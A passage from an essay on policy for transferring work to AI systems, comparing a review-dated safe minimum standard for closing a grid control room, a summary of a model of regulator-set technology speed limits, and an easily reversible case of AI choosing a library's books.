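A regulator could ask an independent panel for its highest plausible estimate of the chance, and refuse the exception if that estimate was above the limit. A low estimate, whether from the panel or from a consultant, would not be enough by itself to get the room closed, because the managers would still have to show that the cost of keeping it open was intolerable.

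This would partly answer Mavrommati and colleagues' complaint that the intolerable-cost exception depends on the judgement of today's decision-makers and, if they rely on money values, on the interests of people alive today. The check would at least make decision-makers write down a figure for what later generations might lose. They could still choose too low a figure, and under nescience the panel's worst case may leave out what goes wrong.

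### A standard with a review date

A permanent standard would sacrifice a large benefit if the AI system turned out to be sound. In the original example, an operator that keeps the control room open permanently gains nothing, while one that keeps it open for a year and then decides whether to close it gains 70 on average.

In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) make a theoretical argument for limits that change as people learn. In their model, a regulator and a company learn about a technology both by using it more and by waiting, and expansion is irreversible. The company may know more than the regulator, and it may care less about harm to others or gain more from success. The regulator caps how far the company can expand in each period and adjusts the cap as evidence arrives.

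They prove that no other policy gives society a better guaranteed result, whatever the company knows and however strong its bias. If the company expands more slowly than the cap allows, it may have seen private evidence of danger. Since it worries less about harm than society does, a danger that slows it down would worry society even more. If it wants to go faster, the cap stops it. Of the policies with this guarantee, the cap is also the only one the regulator would have no reason to abandon later, which matters because governments often repeal conservation rules.

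The cap resembles a safe minimum standard, except that the regulator computes it starting from its own estimate of the chance that the technology is harmful. The model therefore gives more support to limits that change with the evidence than to limits set without probabilities. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limits should be, who should set them and how to enforce them.

When the review date comes, the grid operator should keep the engineers unless the evidence justifies letting them go. Otherwise the standard would expire if nobody did the review. The managers should also decide beforehand what evidence would be enough. They would learn more from sending the engineers home for a week, on call nearby, than from another quiet year with the engineers present.

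### When the transfer is easy to reverse

Letting an AI system choose a city library's new books differs from closing the control room in almost every way that matters.

| | Closing the control room | Letting AI choose library books |
|---|---|---|
| Going back to human control | Takes years of hiring and training | A librarian can take over next month |
| Relevant evidence | Almost none about a grid without engineers | Loan records for every book |
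| A serious mistake | A long blackout | Shelves of unread books |
| Cost of keeping people in practice | 0.2% of customers' bills | A large share of what the AI would save |
| Better method | A standard with a review date | An ordinary calculation |

Suppose the library spends $50,000 on books every three months, and the AI system would save $30,000 a year in staff time. If the system chose badly, the librarians would notice within three months, by which time it might have wasted half the budget, or $25,000. Even with a 30% chance of this, the expected loss is $7,500. Waiting a year to study the system would cost more than trying it, and the librarians might learn less from it. A rule that librarians must keep choosing a fixed share of the books would add expense and protect very little.

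The library does have to make sure that it can go back. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* cites research in business strategy that sets three conditions for treating a staged decision as an option. The organisation needs a credible right to choose later, a limit on what it can lose, and a real decision to make. The library would meet these conditions if it could cancel the contract at a month's notice and somebody looked at the loan records, but not if it signed for ten years and dismissed every librarian who knew what its readers liked.
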